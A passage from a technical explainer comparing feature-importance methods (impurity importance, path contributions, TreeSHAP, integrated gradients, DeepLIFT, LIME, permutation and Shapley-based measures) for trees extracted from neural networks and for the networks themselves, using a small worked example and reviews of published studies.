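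In the single-split tree, x3 has all the importance. In the two-split tree, the scores of 1/8 for x1 and 1/4 for x2 become 1/3 and 2/3 after normalization.

Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, proves that when variance is the impurity measure, the unnormalized scores add up to the label variance that the tree explains. An extracted tree's labels are the network's outputs, so dividing this sum by the variance of those outputs gives the tree's fidelity on the inputs used to grow it. Normalization discards this information, because the normalized scores sum to 1 whether the tree's fidelity is 0.5 or 1.

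Scornet shows that if the features are independent and the function is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, each feature's importance score approaches the variance of its own term. This is the main-effect share of output variance described earlier. If features interact or depend on one another, the score is "intrinsically ill-defined" because it varies with the tree.

In the running example, the two main effects and the interaction each account for a third of the network's output variance. The two-split tree tests x1 first, so x1's importance includes only its main effect, while x2's includes its main effect and the whole interaction. If the tree tested x2 first, the interaction would count toward x1's importance instead.

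Averaging the scores over both orders gives 1/2 to each feature. Scornet concludes that with interactions or dependent features, impurity importance has to come from many trees. This is a problem for tree extraction, since people usually extract a single tree so they can read it. Averaging also doesn't exclude x3, because many of the trees will split on it if the queries stay close to the data.

### Features with many possible split points

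Impurity importance also favors features that can be split in many ways. A yes-or-no feature allows one split. A numerical feature with 20 values allows 19, and a feature with 20 unordered categories allows 524,287 ways of dividing the categories into two groups. With so many candidates, an algorithm is likely to find a split that separates the labels by chance.

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, tested impurity and permutation importance on data whose labels were assigned by coin flip. They generated 120 examples with one continuous feature and four categorical features, which had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. None of the features was related to the label, so a good measure would give them all equal importance. Over 1,000 repetitions, impurity importance was strongly biased toward the continuous feature and those with many categories.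 Permutation importance was close to zero on average for all five features, but it varied more between runs for those with more categories.

A larger sample did not remove the bias. *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* (2019) describes a similar simulation with 1,000 examples, in which all five useless features had positive scores and those with more categories scored higher. It warns that screening features by these scores might rank gender below age merely because gender has fewer values.

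The size of the effect depends on how many examples reach a node. If a node has n examples and impurity H, a random split unrelated to the labels still reduces the impurity by H/(n − 1) on average. When H is 1/2, the reduction is 0.026 for 20 examples and 0.0005 for 1,000. The best of many such splits reduces the impurity more. *Understanding Random Forests*, a 2014 doctoral thesis, therefore recommends counting only the nodes where the impurity estimate is reliable.

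Extraction with queries can therefore make this bias small. With Craven and Shavlik's minimum of 1,000 inputs per node, few splits will look good by chance. An extraction algorithm can also draw a large set of fresh queries and recompute the reduction at every split, so that splits that worked only by chance score close to zero. For data sets of fixed size, Nembrini, König and Wright's *The revival of the Gini importance?* (2018) offers a corrected version of impurity importance that takes almost no longer to compute.

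Changing the formula does not entirely solve the problem, because once the tree splits on a useless feature by chance, its output depends on that feature. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) notes that the preference for features with many values affects Shapley values on trees as well as impurity importance. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) proposes computing a range for each Shapley value and using the pessimistic end. This reduced the scores of useless features with many values, but the paper does not claim that it removes all of the bias.

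### Contributions along a decision path

Impurity importance is global. For a single prediction, a simple approach is to follow the input from the root to its leaf and record how the average output changes at each step:

$$c_j(x) = \sum_{t \text{ on the path, splits on } j} \left(\bar{y}_{\text{child}(t)} - \bar{y}_t\right)$$

Here ȳ_t is the average label at node t, and child(t) is the node the input goes to next. The contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average at the root. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) calls them Saabas values, after Saabas, who proposed them in unpublished work.

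In the two-split tree, the average output at the root is 3/4. The input (0, 1, 1) has x1 = 0, so it goes to a node where the average is 1/2, and x1 contributes −1/4. Since x2 is 1, the input then reaches a leaf with an output of 1, so x2 contributes 1/2. The table compares these contributions with the network's interventional Shapley values, computed with the four data rows as the background.

| Input | Path, x1 | Path, x2 | Network's Shapley, x1 | Network's Shapley, x2 |
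|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | −1/4 | −1/2 | −3/8 | −3/8 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1/4 | 0 | 3/8 | −1/8 |
| (0, 1, 1) | −1/4 | 1/2 | −1/8 | 3/8 |
| (1, 1, 2) | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

For (1, 1, 2), x1 receives all the credit because the path ends before the tree tests x2. For (0, 0, 0), x2 receives twice as much credit as x1, although the network treats the two alike. The mean absolute contribution is 1/4 for both features, so the global average does not show this fault.

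Lundberg and colleagues note that path contributions closely parallel impurity importance. When variance is the impurity measure, the reduction from a split, weighted by the node's share of examples, equals the average squared step at that split. Both measures account for features in only one order, the order in which the tree tests them, while the Shapley value averages over all orders.

The order of splits matters more in deeper trees. For example, a function might be 1 if five independent yes-or-no features are all true and 0 otherwise, with each feature true half the time. The average output is 1/32 at the root and doubles with each true answer. When all five are true, the first feature on the path contributes 1/32 and the last contributes 1/2, or 16 times as much. The last feature's impurity importance is also 16 times the first's. The Shapley value is about 0.19 for all five.

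*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows that the order in which a tree tests features can even make a feature's score fall when the model starts to rely on it more. In the paper's example, model A gives a patient a risk score of 80 if the patient has both a fever and a cough, and 0 otherwise. Model B is the same but adds 10 points for a cough. The tree for model A tests fever first, but the tree for model B tests cough first because cough matters more in that model. The table gives the scores when all four combinations of symptoms are equally common. The local scores are for a patient with both symptoms.

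| Measure | Fever, model A | Cough, model A | Fever, model B | Cough, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance (variance) | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Path contribution | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Shapley value | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |

The first two measures score cough lower in model B than in model A, and lower than fever. Only cough's Shapley value rises from model A to model B. This disagreement matters for extracted trees because a small change in the queries can change which feature comes first.

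### TreeSHAP

Computing Shapley values directly requires evaluating every coalition of features, and 100 features have about 10^30 coalitions. TreeSHAP, an algorithm from the 2018 paper, avoids most of this work by using the structure of the tree. It has two forms, which differ in how they treat absent features.

The **path-dependent** form uses only the tree and the number of examples that reached each node. To find the value of a coalition S for an input x, the algorithm starts at the root. If a node tests a feature in S, it follows the branch that x takes. If the feature is not in S, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by its share of the node's examples.

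The simple version of this calculation repeats these steps for every coalition. The fast version goes through the tree once, and records at each node what proportion of the coalitions of each size would reach it. For T trees with at most L leaves and a maximum depth of D, the time grows as

$$O(T L D^2)$$

which no longer depends exponentially on the number of features. Lundberg and colleagues report that explaining one prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, took 0.08 seconds.

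The **interventional** form also needs a set of R background inputs. For each background input, the algorithm follows x and the background input down the tree together. Where they take different branches, it follows both and keeps track of which of the two supplied each feature. Every leaf it reaches therefore corresponds to some hybrid of the two inputs. The algorithm combines the values of these leaves with the Shapley weights, then averages over the background set. The time grows as

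$$O(T R L)$$

When we explain (1, 1, 2) with the two-split tree, for example, only the background row (0, 0, 0) contributes, because the tree already outputs 1 for the other rows. Against that row, x1 and x2 receive 1/2 each. Averaging over all four rows gives 1/8 each, the same as for the network.

Lundberg and colleagues used 200 background inputs. With that many inputs and trees of depth 10, the interventional form takes about twice as many steps as the path-dependent form, ignoring constant factors. For one extracted tree with 32 leaves, the interventional form takes a few thousand steps per prediction, so speed is little reason to choose the path-dependent form.

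A strong reason to avoid this method is that it implicitly assumes the features used for splitting are independent of the others, as *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) points out. When they are not, the values depend on the order of the tests as well as on the function that the tree computes.

The running example shows this if x1 and x2 are correlated. Suppose both are 0 in 40% of the data, both are 1 in another 40%, and each of the two mixed pairs makes up 10%. The average output is then 0.6. We use the input (0, 0, 0) and the tree that tests x1 first.

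- If only x1 is present, the algorithm goes to the node for x1 = 0 and averages there. Only a fifth of the rows at that node have x2 = 1, so the value is 0.2.
- If only x2 is present, the algorithm averages over both branches at the root. One leads to an output of 1 and the other to an output of 0, so the value is 0.5.

The first of these numbers is a conditional average, and the second is an interventional one. Using conditional averages gives Shapley values of −0.45 for x1 and −0.15 for x2. A tree that tests x2 first computes the same function, but its conditional values are −0.15 for x1 and −0.45 for x2. The interventional values are −0.3 for both features with either tree.

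Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, constructed a similar pair of trees that give the same output for every input. A training algorithm would rate the two almost equally, because the variance remaining after the first split is about 0.160 for one and 0.158 for the other. Yet for 27% of the data, path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks the two features in opposite orders, with values of about −0.49 and −0.25 for one tree and −0.29 and −0.45 for the other. More data would not help, because the path-dependent values do not in general converge to either the interventional or the conditional ones. In an example from *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024), one feature's value has opposite signs in two equivalent trees.

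The two forms of TreeSHAP, path-dependent and interventional, agree when features are independent, as Filom and colleagues note. They therefore nearly coincide on a tree grown from queries whose features were drawn independently. The reference is then the average over the queries, not over real data, because the tree's node counts come from the queries. The software's default was path-dependent in the 2019 paper but interventional by the time Filom and colleagues wrote, so a study should state which form it used.

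### Faults of the measure and faults of the tree

Every formula gives the same answer for the single-split tree. The Shapley value of x3 is 1/4 for the three rows with an output of 1 and −3/4 for the row with an output of 0, so its mean absolute value is 0.375. The Shapley values of x1 and x2 are 0.

| Measure | Single-split tree (x1, x2, x3) | Two-split tree (x1, x2, x3) | Network (x1, x2, x3) |
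|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance, normalized | 0, 0, 1 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | undefined |
| Path contributions at (1, 1, 2) | 0, 0, 1/4 | 1/4, 0, 0 | undefined |
| Interventional Shapley at (1, 1, 2) | 0, 0, 1/4 | 1/8, 1/8, 0 | 1/8, 1/8, 0 |
| Interventional Shapley, mean absolute | 0, 0, 0.375 | 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0 |

As the first comparison of these trees showed, x3 gets its importance in the single-split tree from a fault in the tree itself. No formula applied to this tree could recover the importance of x1 and x2. Fixing this requires a different tree, built with different queries or a different rule for choosing splits.

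The unequal importance of x1 and x2 in the two-split tree is an error caused by the measure, as are the order effects in path contributions and path-dependent TreeSHAP. Using the interventional Shapley value or permutation importance instead removes these errors without changing the tree.

The bias toward features with many split points comes from faults in both the tree and the importance measure. The tree can choose a split that reduces impurity only by chance, and the measure then counts that reduction toward the feature's importance.

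### Boosted trees for intensive-care data

Researchers have used these formulas to draw conclusions about real networks. *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain* (Che, Purushotham and colleagues, 2015) studied 398 patients with acute respiratory failure at Children's Hospital Los Angeles. Each patient had 27 fixed features, such as the admission diagnosis, and 21 measurements for each of the first four days on a ventilator. Removing two empty columns left 109 features. The two tasks were to predict whether a patient would die within 60 days and whether a patient would have 14 or fewer ventilator-free days.

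They trained three kinds of network: an ordinary feedforward network, an autoencoder with a prediction layer, and an LSTM, which reads a time series step by step. They then fitted gradient boosted trees to each network's predicted probabilities. Boosting builds a sequence of small trees, here up to 100 of depth 3, each correcting the errors of those before it. The table shows the results for predicting death. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

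| Network | AUC of the network | AUC of boosted trees imitating it | AUC of one tree imitating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 0.729 | 0.757 | 0.668 |
| Autoencoder | 0.731 | 0.738 | 0.714 |
| LSTM | 0.773 | 0.767 | 0.712 |

Boosted trees trained directly on the true outcomes had an AUC of 0.723, so imitating a network gave better predictions than learning from the outcomes alone. But all these figures compare predictions with patients' actual outcomes, and Che and colleagues do not report the trees' fidelity to the networks. A perfect copy of the feedforward network would have had an AUC of 0.729, whereas the boosted trees trained to imitate it had an AUC of 0.757, so they must have ranked some patients differently.

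They then listed the most important features in each set of boosted trees. For the trees that imitated the feedforward network, the top four for predicting death were mean airway pressure on day 1 (0.031), the change in a blood-oxygen ratio on day 1 (0.031), blood pH on day 1 (0.029) and PIM2, a standard mortality score for children (0.027). If the scores sum to 1, as is normal in the software they used, equally important features would each score about 0.009, and the top four account for only 12% of the total. Their scores are nearly tied, so their order means little.

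Almost all the top features were daily measurements, and the highest-ranked fixed features included PIM2 and another clinical risk score. The networks may have relied on these, but the bias toward features with many split points could produce a similar list. Blood gases and risk scores have many values, whereas fixed features such as diagnoses may have only two, although one list did include a fixed feature labeled "unplanned", presumably a yes-or-no field. Boosted trees also have this bias. *Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance* (2023) describes a synthetic test in which two noise features had higher impurity importance than the feature that mattered. With only 398 patients and no generated queries, some splits could also be due to chance.

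The study contains one partial check on whether the importance scores apply to the network. The LSTM received only the daily measurements, so the 27 fixed features could not influence it. The boosted trees that imitated it received all 109 features and could have used the fixed ones as substitutes, as the single-split tree uses x3. No fixed feature appeared among the top four for the LSTM in either task, although some did for the feedforward network. This is weak evidence, because none appeared for the autoencoder either, which did receive the fixed features. The lists also do not show whether the fixed features scored close to zero or just below the top four. Dropping the fixed features changed the AUC of the trees that imitated the LSTM by only 0.0001 for predicting death, which suggests that these trees hardly used them for that task.

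### Random forests on eight data sets

Palczewska and Markowska-Kaczmar (2021), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Prediction for a Single Instance via Random Forest Feature Contributions*, used path contributions to explain individual predictions. They trained networks with one hidden layer on eight public data sets and fitted a random forest to each network's predicted classes. They calculated each feature's contribution for a new input by averaging its path contributions over the trees.

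Because the forest only imitates the network, they added a test for deciding when to trust an explanation:

1. Compute the contributions for every input in the forest's training set that both models classify correctly.
2. For each class, find a typical pattern of contributions, either the median or the centers of the main clusters.
3. Compute the contributions for a new input and find the closest typical pattern.
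4. Call the explanation certain if that pattern belongs to the class that the network predicted.

The whole procedure was repeated 50 times. The agreement column below gives the forest's reported accuracy on new inputs. This accuracy appears to measure agreement with the network rather than correctness, because the forest scores 93% on the teaching data, where the network is right only 64% of the time.

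| Data set | Network accuracy | Forest's agreement with network | Certain, using medians | Certain, using clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 97% | 98% | 95% | 97% |
| COX2 (chemical compounds) | 68% | 77% | 74% | 76% |
| German credit | 74% | 81% | 81% | 90% |
| Iris | 95% | 97% | 90% | 93% |
| Seeds | 93% | 92% | 83% | 93% |
| Teaching | 64% | 93% | 70% | 87% |
| Waveform | 86% | 84% | 67% | 74% |
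| Wine | 98% | 94% | 84% | 92% |

Palczewska and Markowska-Kaczmar conclude that for well-trained networks, users can trust the explanation about 80% of the time on average. They also say that in these cases the contributions represent the features' true importance in the network, but the test does not support this claim because it compares only classes.

Path contributions add up to the difference between the forest's prediction and its average output, so they largely determine which class the forest predicts. The closest typical pattern will therefore usually belong to that class. Comparing this class with the network's shows whether the two models agree, but not which features led the network to its prediction, because the procedure never changes the network's inputs or examines its weights.

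Both trees in the running example pass the test on every data row. In the single-split tree, the contributions are (0, 0, 1/4) for every input in class 1 and (0, 0, −3/4) for the one in class 0. Each input matches the pattern of its own class exactly, so all four explanations count as certain, even though they give all the credit to a feature that the network does not use. In the two-split tree, the median pattern for class 1 is (1/4, 0, 0) and the pattern for class 0 is (−1/4, −1/2, 0). Every input is again closest to the pattern of its own class, so these explanations also count as certain, although they have no feature in common with those from the single-split tree.

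Even as a test of whether the two models' predictions agree, the procedure is less direct than comparing their outputs. On the waveform data, the forest agreed with the network on 84% of new inputs, but at most 74% of the explanations counted as certain. For at least a tenth of the inputs, the forest agreed with the network but the explanation was not counted as certain. On the German credit data, the cluster version counted 90% of explanations as certain, although the forest agreed with the network on only 81% of inputs. At least 9% of the inputs therefore had a "certain" explanation from a forest that predicted a different class from the network.

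## Gradient and perturbation methods applied to the network

Researchers usually check a tree's importance scores by comparing them with scores computed on the network itself. Gradient methods use the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its inputs, which requires access to the network's weights. Perturbation methods change the inputs and run the network again, so they also work when the user can only query the network. Both kinds avoid the errors introduced by extracting a tree, but they measure different things, and most of these methods require the user to choose a baseline or a way of changing the inputs.

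### The gradient and gradient times input

The plain gradient is the list of the output's partial derivatives at an input x:

$$\nabla f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\right)$$

The gradient measures the slope of the network's output at a given input. Koenen and Wright (2023) explain in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* that computing it takes one ordinary run of the network and one backward pass from the output to the inputs. The amount of computation hardly depends on the number of features, which makes gradients attractive for images with many thousands of pixels.

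As shown earlier, the network's output in the running example is flat at every data row, so the gradient is zero for every feature. Zero is the correct score for x3, which has no effect, but x1 and x2 get the same score.

This problem is called saturation, and it can occur with a single feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of the network 1 − relu(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero even though x accounts for the whole output. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) describes the general case, where a network applies a threshold that lies away from the data and its gradients are low at every observed point, however much its predictions vary.

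SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added, so it requires a separate gradient computation for each copy. With noise of standard deviation 0.25 on each feature, the average slope in x1 and x2 is about 0.45 at (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), compared with 0 for the plain gradient. At (1, 1, 2) it remains practically zero, because the noise almost never moves the input as far as the ramp.

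Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value:

$$\phi_j(x) = x_j \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x)$$

In a linear model, the gradient times the input is the coefficient times the feature's value, which is the feature's exact contribution to the output. In a network, it approximates the contribution relative to a baseline of all zeros, by assuming that the slope at the input stays the same back to zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that users of the method adopt this baseline implicitly.

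Multiplying by the input does not fix saturation, because the product is still zero when the gradient is zero. On the ramp, the attributions are too large instead. At (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) the slopes for x1 and x2 are 2, so each receives 0.5, for a total of 1, but the output is only 0.5. The linear approximation would reach −0.5 at the zero input, whereas the real output levels off at 0.

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the layers in proportion to each unit's contribution. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier paper on the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, shows that it reduces to gradient times input when all the activations are piecewise linear, as they are with relu. These products of gradient and input can also be read from the leaves of a tree converted exactly from the network, as the next section explains.

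### Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and adds up the slopes along the way:

$$\phi_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

Here α is the fraction of the path covered so far. The scores measure each feature's contribution relative to a baseline, and they add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. A feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero.

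On the path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 2), x1 + x2 equals 2α. The ramp covers sums from 0.25 to 0.75, so the path is on it while α is between 0.125 and 0.375. The slope in x1 is 2 over that quarter of the path and 0 elsewhere, and x1 changes by 1, so the score of x1 is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The score of x2 is also 0.5, and x3 gets 0 because its slope is zero everywhere.

Software replaces the integral with an average over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues report using between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations. The user can check whether the steps are sufficient using completeness. With ten evenly spaced steps ending at the input, only two land on the ramp, and x1 and x2 get 0.4 each. Their total of 0.8 falls short of the true difference of 1, which shows that more steps are needed. With 100 steps, the scores are 0.5 each.

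DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, avoids most of this computation. It records every hidden unit's activation at the baseline and at the input, then replaces each unit's slope with the ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. Between (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 2), the first unit's input rises by 4, from −0.5 to 3.5, and its output rises by 3.5, a ratio of 0.875. The second unit's ratio is 2.5/4 = 0.625. One backward pass then gives x1 a score of 2 × (0.875 − 0.625) = 0.5, the same as integrated gradients.

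Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can produce different scores for two networks that compute the same function with different hidden units. Gradients and integrated gradients depend only on the function.

### Occlusion and permutation importance

Occlusion replaces one feature with a baseline value and records the change in the output:

$$\phi_j(x) = f(x) - f(x'_j, x_{-j})$$

Occlusion takes d + 1 runs for d features and measures each feature's contribution separately, relative to a baseline. At (1, 1, 2), with a baseline of zeros, it gives x1 and x2 scores of 0, because either feature alone keeps the output at 1. Shrikumar and colleagues use almost the same two-input network to show that occlusion and gradients both fail under saturation. At (1, 0, 1), occlusion gives x1 a score of 1, because no other feature can make up for its removal.

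Occluding pairs of features would reveal the joint effect at (1, 1, 2). But 100 features have 4,950 pairs, and occluding pairs can still miss an effect if three features can substitute for one another.

Permutation importance, the scrambling measure from the first section, applies the same idea to a whole data set. It shuffles one column of the data, runs the network on the altered rows, and computes the rise in error. Each shuffle takes one run per row, so shuffling each of 100 features once in a data set of 1,000 rows takes 100,000 runs, plus 1,000 for the original rows. Another version needs no labels because it compares the new outputs with the original ones.

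In the running example, shuffling either x1 or x2 changes the output with probability 0.25, as calculated earlier, and shuffling x3 never changes it. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, connect these numbers to shares of output variance. If the error is squared and the network makes no mistakes, permutation importance is twice the total Sobol index, which combines a feature's main effect with all its interactions. The output variance here is 3/16, and the total index of x1 is two thirds of that, or 1/8, so its permutation importance is 0.25. They also cite a proof that a free shuffle gives a score of exactly zero only if the model does not depend on the feature.

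### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple surrogate around one input. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, describe three steps:

1. Generate perturbed inputs around x by randomly changing feature values, and run the network on each.
2. Weight each perturbed input by its closeness to x.
3. Fit an interpretable model g, usually a linear one, to the weighted outputs.

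The fitted model minimizes

$$L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where L is the weighted error, π_x the weighting and Ω a penalty for complexity. If g is linear, its coefficients are the importance scores. If g is a tree, LIME is itself a form of tree extraction, restricted to the neighborhood of one input. The cost is one run per perturbed input.

A linear LIME score is a slope averaged over a neighborhood, so it depends on the neighborhood's size. Suppose LIME perturbs (1, 1, 2) by setting each feature to 0 or leaving it unchanged, in every combination, and weights each resulting input by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from (1, 1, 2). The coefficients of x1 and x2 are then each 0.47 for σ = 3, 0.27 for σ = 1 and 0.02 for σ = 0.5. LIME roughly agrees with integrated gradients when the neighborhood is wide, and it agrees with the plain gradient when the neighborhood is narrow.

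The coefficient of x3 is zero for every σ when all the combinations occur equally often. In a random sample it will usually differ slightly from zero, because x3 will be correlated by chance with the errors of the linear fit. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos list this kind of instability and the difficulty of choosing σ as common motives for the many variants of LIME.

### Sampled Shapley values and global measures

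One simple way to estimate Shapley values is to start from the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time, in a random order. The change in the output when a feature is switched is its contribution for that order, and the average of its contributions over many random orders estimates its Shapley value. Each order takes d runs of the network, one per feature, once the output at the baseline is known.

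At (1, 1, 2), with a baseline of zeros, x1 contributes 1 if it comes before x2 in the order and 0 otherwise. Its true Shapley value is 0.5. An estimate from 100 orders has a standard error of 0.05, and reducing this to 0.005 takes 10,000 orders. The estimate for x3 is exactly 0 for any number of orders. With the four data rows as background instead of a single baseline, the mean absolute Shapley values for x1, x2 and x3 are 0.25, 0.25 and 0, as in the previous section.

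Sundararajan and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding for images. A 100 by 100 pixel image has 10,000 features, so a single ordering of them takes 10,000 runs, far more than integrated gradients need for the whole explanation.

Two global measures apply the Shapley formula to a data set rather than a single prediction. Shapley effects, which go back to work by Art Owen in 2014, define the value of a coalition as the output variance that its features explain:

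$$v(S) = \mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S]\bigr)$$

SAGE comes from the 2020 paper on additive importance measures mentioned in the first section. It uses the reduction in error instead:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[L(Y, f_\varnothing)] - \mathbb{E}[L(Y, f_S(X_S))]$$

where f_S is the network's average output when only the features in S are known, and f_∅ is its average when none are. Shapley effects therefore measure a share of output variance, and SAGE measures loss of accuracy. Both divide interactions evenly among the features involved, which Sobol indices and permutation importance do not.

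With squared error, the two agree on the running example because the network makes no mistakes. If the features vary independently, x1 alone explains a variance of 1/16 and adds 2/16 when x2 is already known. Its score is the average of these, 3/32, which is half of the total variance of 3/16. x2 gets the other half, and x3 gets 0.

If x3 keeps its link to x1 and x2, however, the Shapley effects of x1, x2 and x3 are 2/9, 2/9 and 5/9 of the total, so the feature that the network ignores gets more than half the credit. A measurement on the network gives x3 zero only when the method changes features independently of one another.

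These global measures require the most computation, because each value of f_S is an average over several runs. With 100 features, 1,000 random orders and 50 draws for each coalition, an estimate takes five million runs.

The table summarizes the methods for d features and n data rows. Its first six rows give scores for the input (1, 1, 2), using a baseline of zeros where the method needs one. The last three rows give global scores, with features changed independently.

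| Method | What it measures | Cost | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope at a point | One run, one backward pass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | Approximate contribution | One run, one backward pass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Contribution | 20 to 300 gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Occlusion | Contribution, one feature at a time | d + 1 runs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME | Slope over a neighborhood | One run per perturbed input | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 |
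| Sampled Shapley values | Contribution | d runs per order | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Permutation importance | Loss of accuracy | n runs per feature and shuffle | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Shapley effects | Share of output variance | d runs per order, times draws | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| SAGE, squared error | Loss of accuracy | d runs per order, times draws | 3/32 | 3/32 | 0 |

### How the baseline changes the scores

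*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) shows the effect of the baseline with a simulated outcome that includes the plain term X2, where X2 averages 2. The feature contributes 2 on average relative to a baseline of zero, but 0 on average relative to its own mean. With the mean as baseline, a case with X2 close to 2 gets a score near zero. Both results are correct, but a ranking of features for that case could put X2 near the top or at the bottom, depending on the baseline.

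The average input can be a particularly misleading baseline. In the running example it is (0.5, 0.5, 1), a row that never occurs. The network's output there is 1, above its average of 3/4. Integrated gradients from this baseline give every feature a score of zero at three of the four rows, because the path stays on the flat part of the function. Only (0, 0, 0) gets nonzero scores, −0.5 each for x1 and x2.

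Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to choose a baseline based on what they want to measure differences against. For handwritten digits they used an all-black image, since black is the background. For DNA sequences they used either the typical frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the output is near zero, so that the scores add up to approximately the output.

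Another solution is to use many data rows as baselines and average the results. Integrated gradients averaged this way is called expected gradients, and its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. The amount of computation grows with the number of baselines, and the user still has to decide which population supplies the rows. A loan applicant's scores will differ depending on whether the baselines come from all applicants or only those the bank accepted.

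### Hybrid inputs

Occlusion, permutation importance and interventional Shapley values all run the network on inputs in which some feature values have been replaced. Hooker and Mentch argue that this makes the methods unreliable when features are correlated, because the network has to extrapolate to regions with little or no training data. For instance, shuffling pregnancy status independently of sex can create inputs that describe pregnant men.

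In one simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, and the first five features all had a weight of 1. With 2,000 observations and independent features, permutation importance ranked the features correctly for neural networks with 20 hidden units. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, the networks' permutation scores ranked them above the other three with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. A linear model fitted to the same data kept the correct ranking.

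To find out why, they trained 100 networks on data in which only one of two correlated features mattered. The networks' predictions varied much more away from the data, where training had barely constrained them, than near it. The importance scores from shuffling reflected this variation.

Whether this is an error depends on what the scores are for. Hooker and Mentch judge the scores by the weights in the simulated process, and by that standard the ranking is wrong. But the networks did respond to the shuffled inputs as the scores indicate. For someone who wants to know what a particular network computes, its erratic behavior at hybrid inputs is a real property, although it may never affect an actual case.

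The usual remedy is to restrict the changes. Borgonovo and colleagues transform each feature to a normal distribution, predict it from the other features, shuffle only the prediction errors, and transform the result back. They prove that if a Gaussian copula describes the dependence between the features, the new rows follow the same distribution as the original data. Hooker and Mentch recommend similar conditional methods, or retraining the network without the feature. Both approaches take more computation because each needs at least one additional model.

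They also change what the score means. For a linear model, Hooker and Mentch show that ordinary permutation importance is proportional to the squared coefficient times the feature's variance. The conditional version replaces this variance with the part that the other features cannot predict. For two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, that part is 19% of the variance, so each feature's score falls by about four fifths even though the model's coefficients are unchanged.

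In the running example, any two features determine the third, so a shuffle that produces only combinations found in the data can't change any values, and all three conditional scores are 0. Borgonovo and colleagues describe their scores as the importance of the unique information in a feature, and no feature in this data has unique information. Restricting the changes in this way prevents extrapolation, but here the scores no longer show that the network uses x1 and x2 and not x3.

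Integrated gradients avoid hybrids in the strict sense, but the straight path usually passes through unrealistic inputs as well, such as a photograph at a tenth of its brightness. The scores can depend entirely on what happens there. Consider another network:

g(x1, x2, x3) = relu(2x2 − 1) + relu(x1 − relu(2x2 − 1))

g has the same output as the running example for every combination of zeros and ones in x1 and x2, and differs only at intermediate values that the data never contain. Occlusion, permutation importance and Shapley values computed against the data rows are therefore identical for the two networks. But g always equals x1 along the path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 2), so integrated gradients give x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0.

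### Randomization checks

If a method's scores hardly change when the network changes, they can't be describing the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this idea to test the heat maps that researchers use to show which pixels matter. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either cumulatively from one end of the network or in one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, describes their second test, in which they trained another network on the same images with shuffled labels.

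According to the review, guided backpropagation and the related Guided Grad-CAM were the two methods that failed. Guided backpropagation resembles the plain gradient but discards negative signals at each hidden unit during the backward pass. At (1, 1, 2) in the running example, it would discard the signal through the second unit, which has a weight of −1, and give x1 and x2 scores of 2 each. Their true slopes are zero because the discarded signal cancels the rest.

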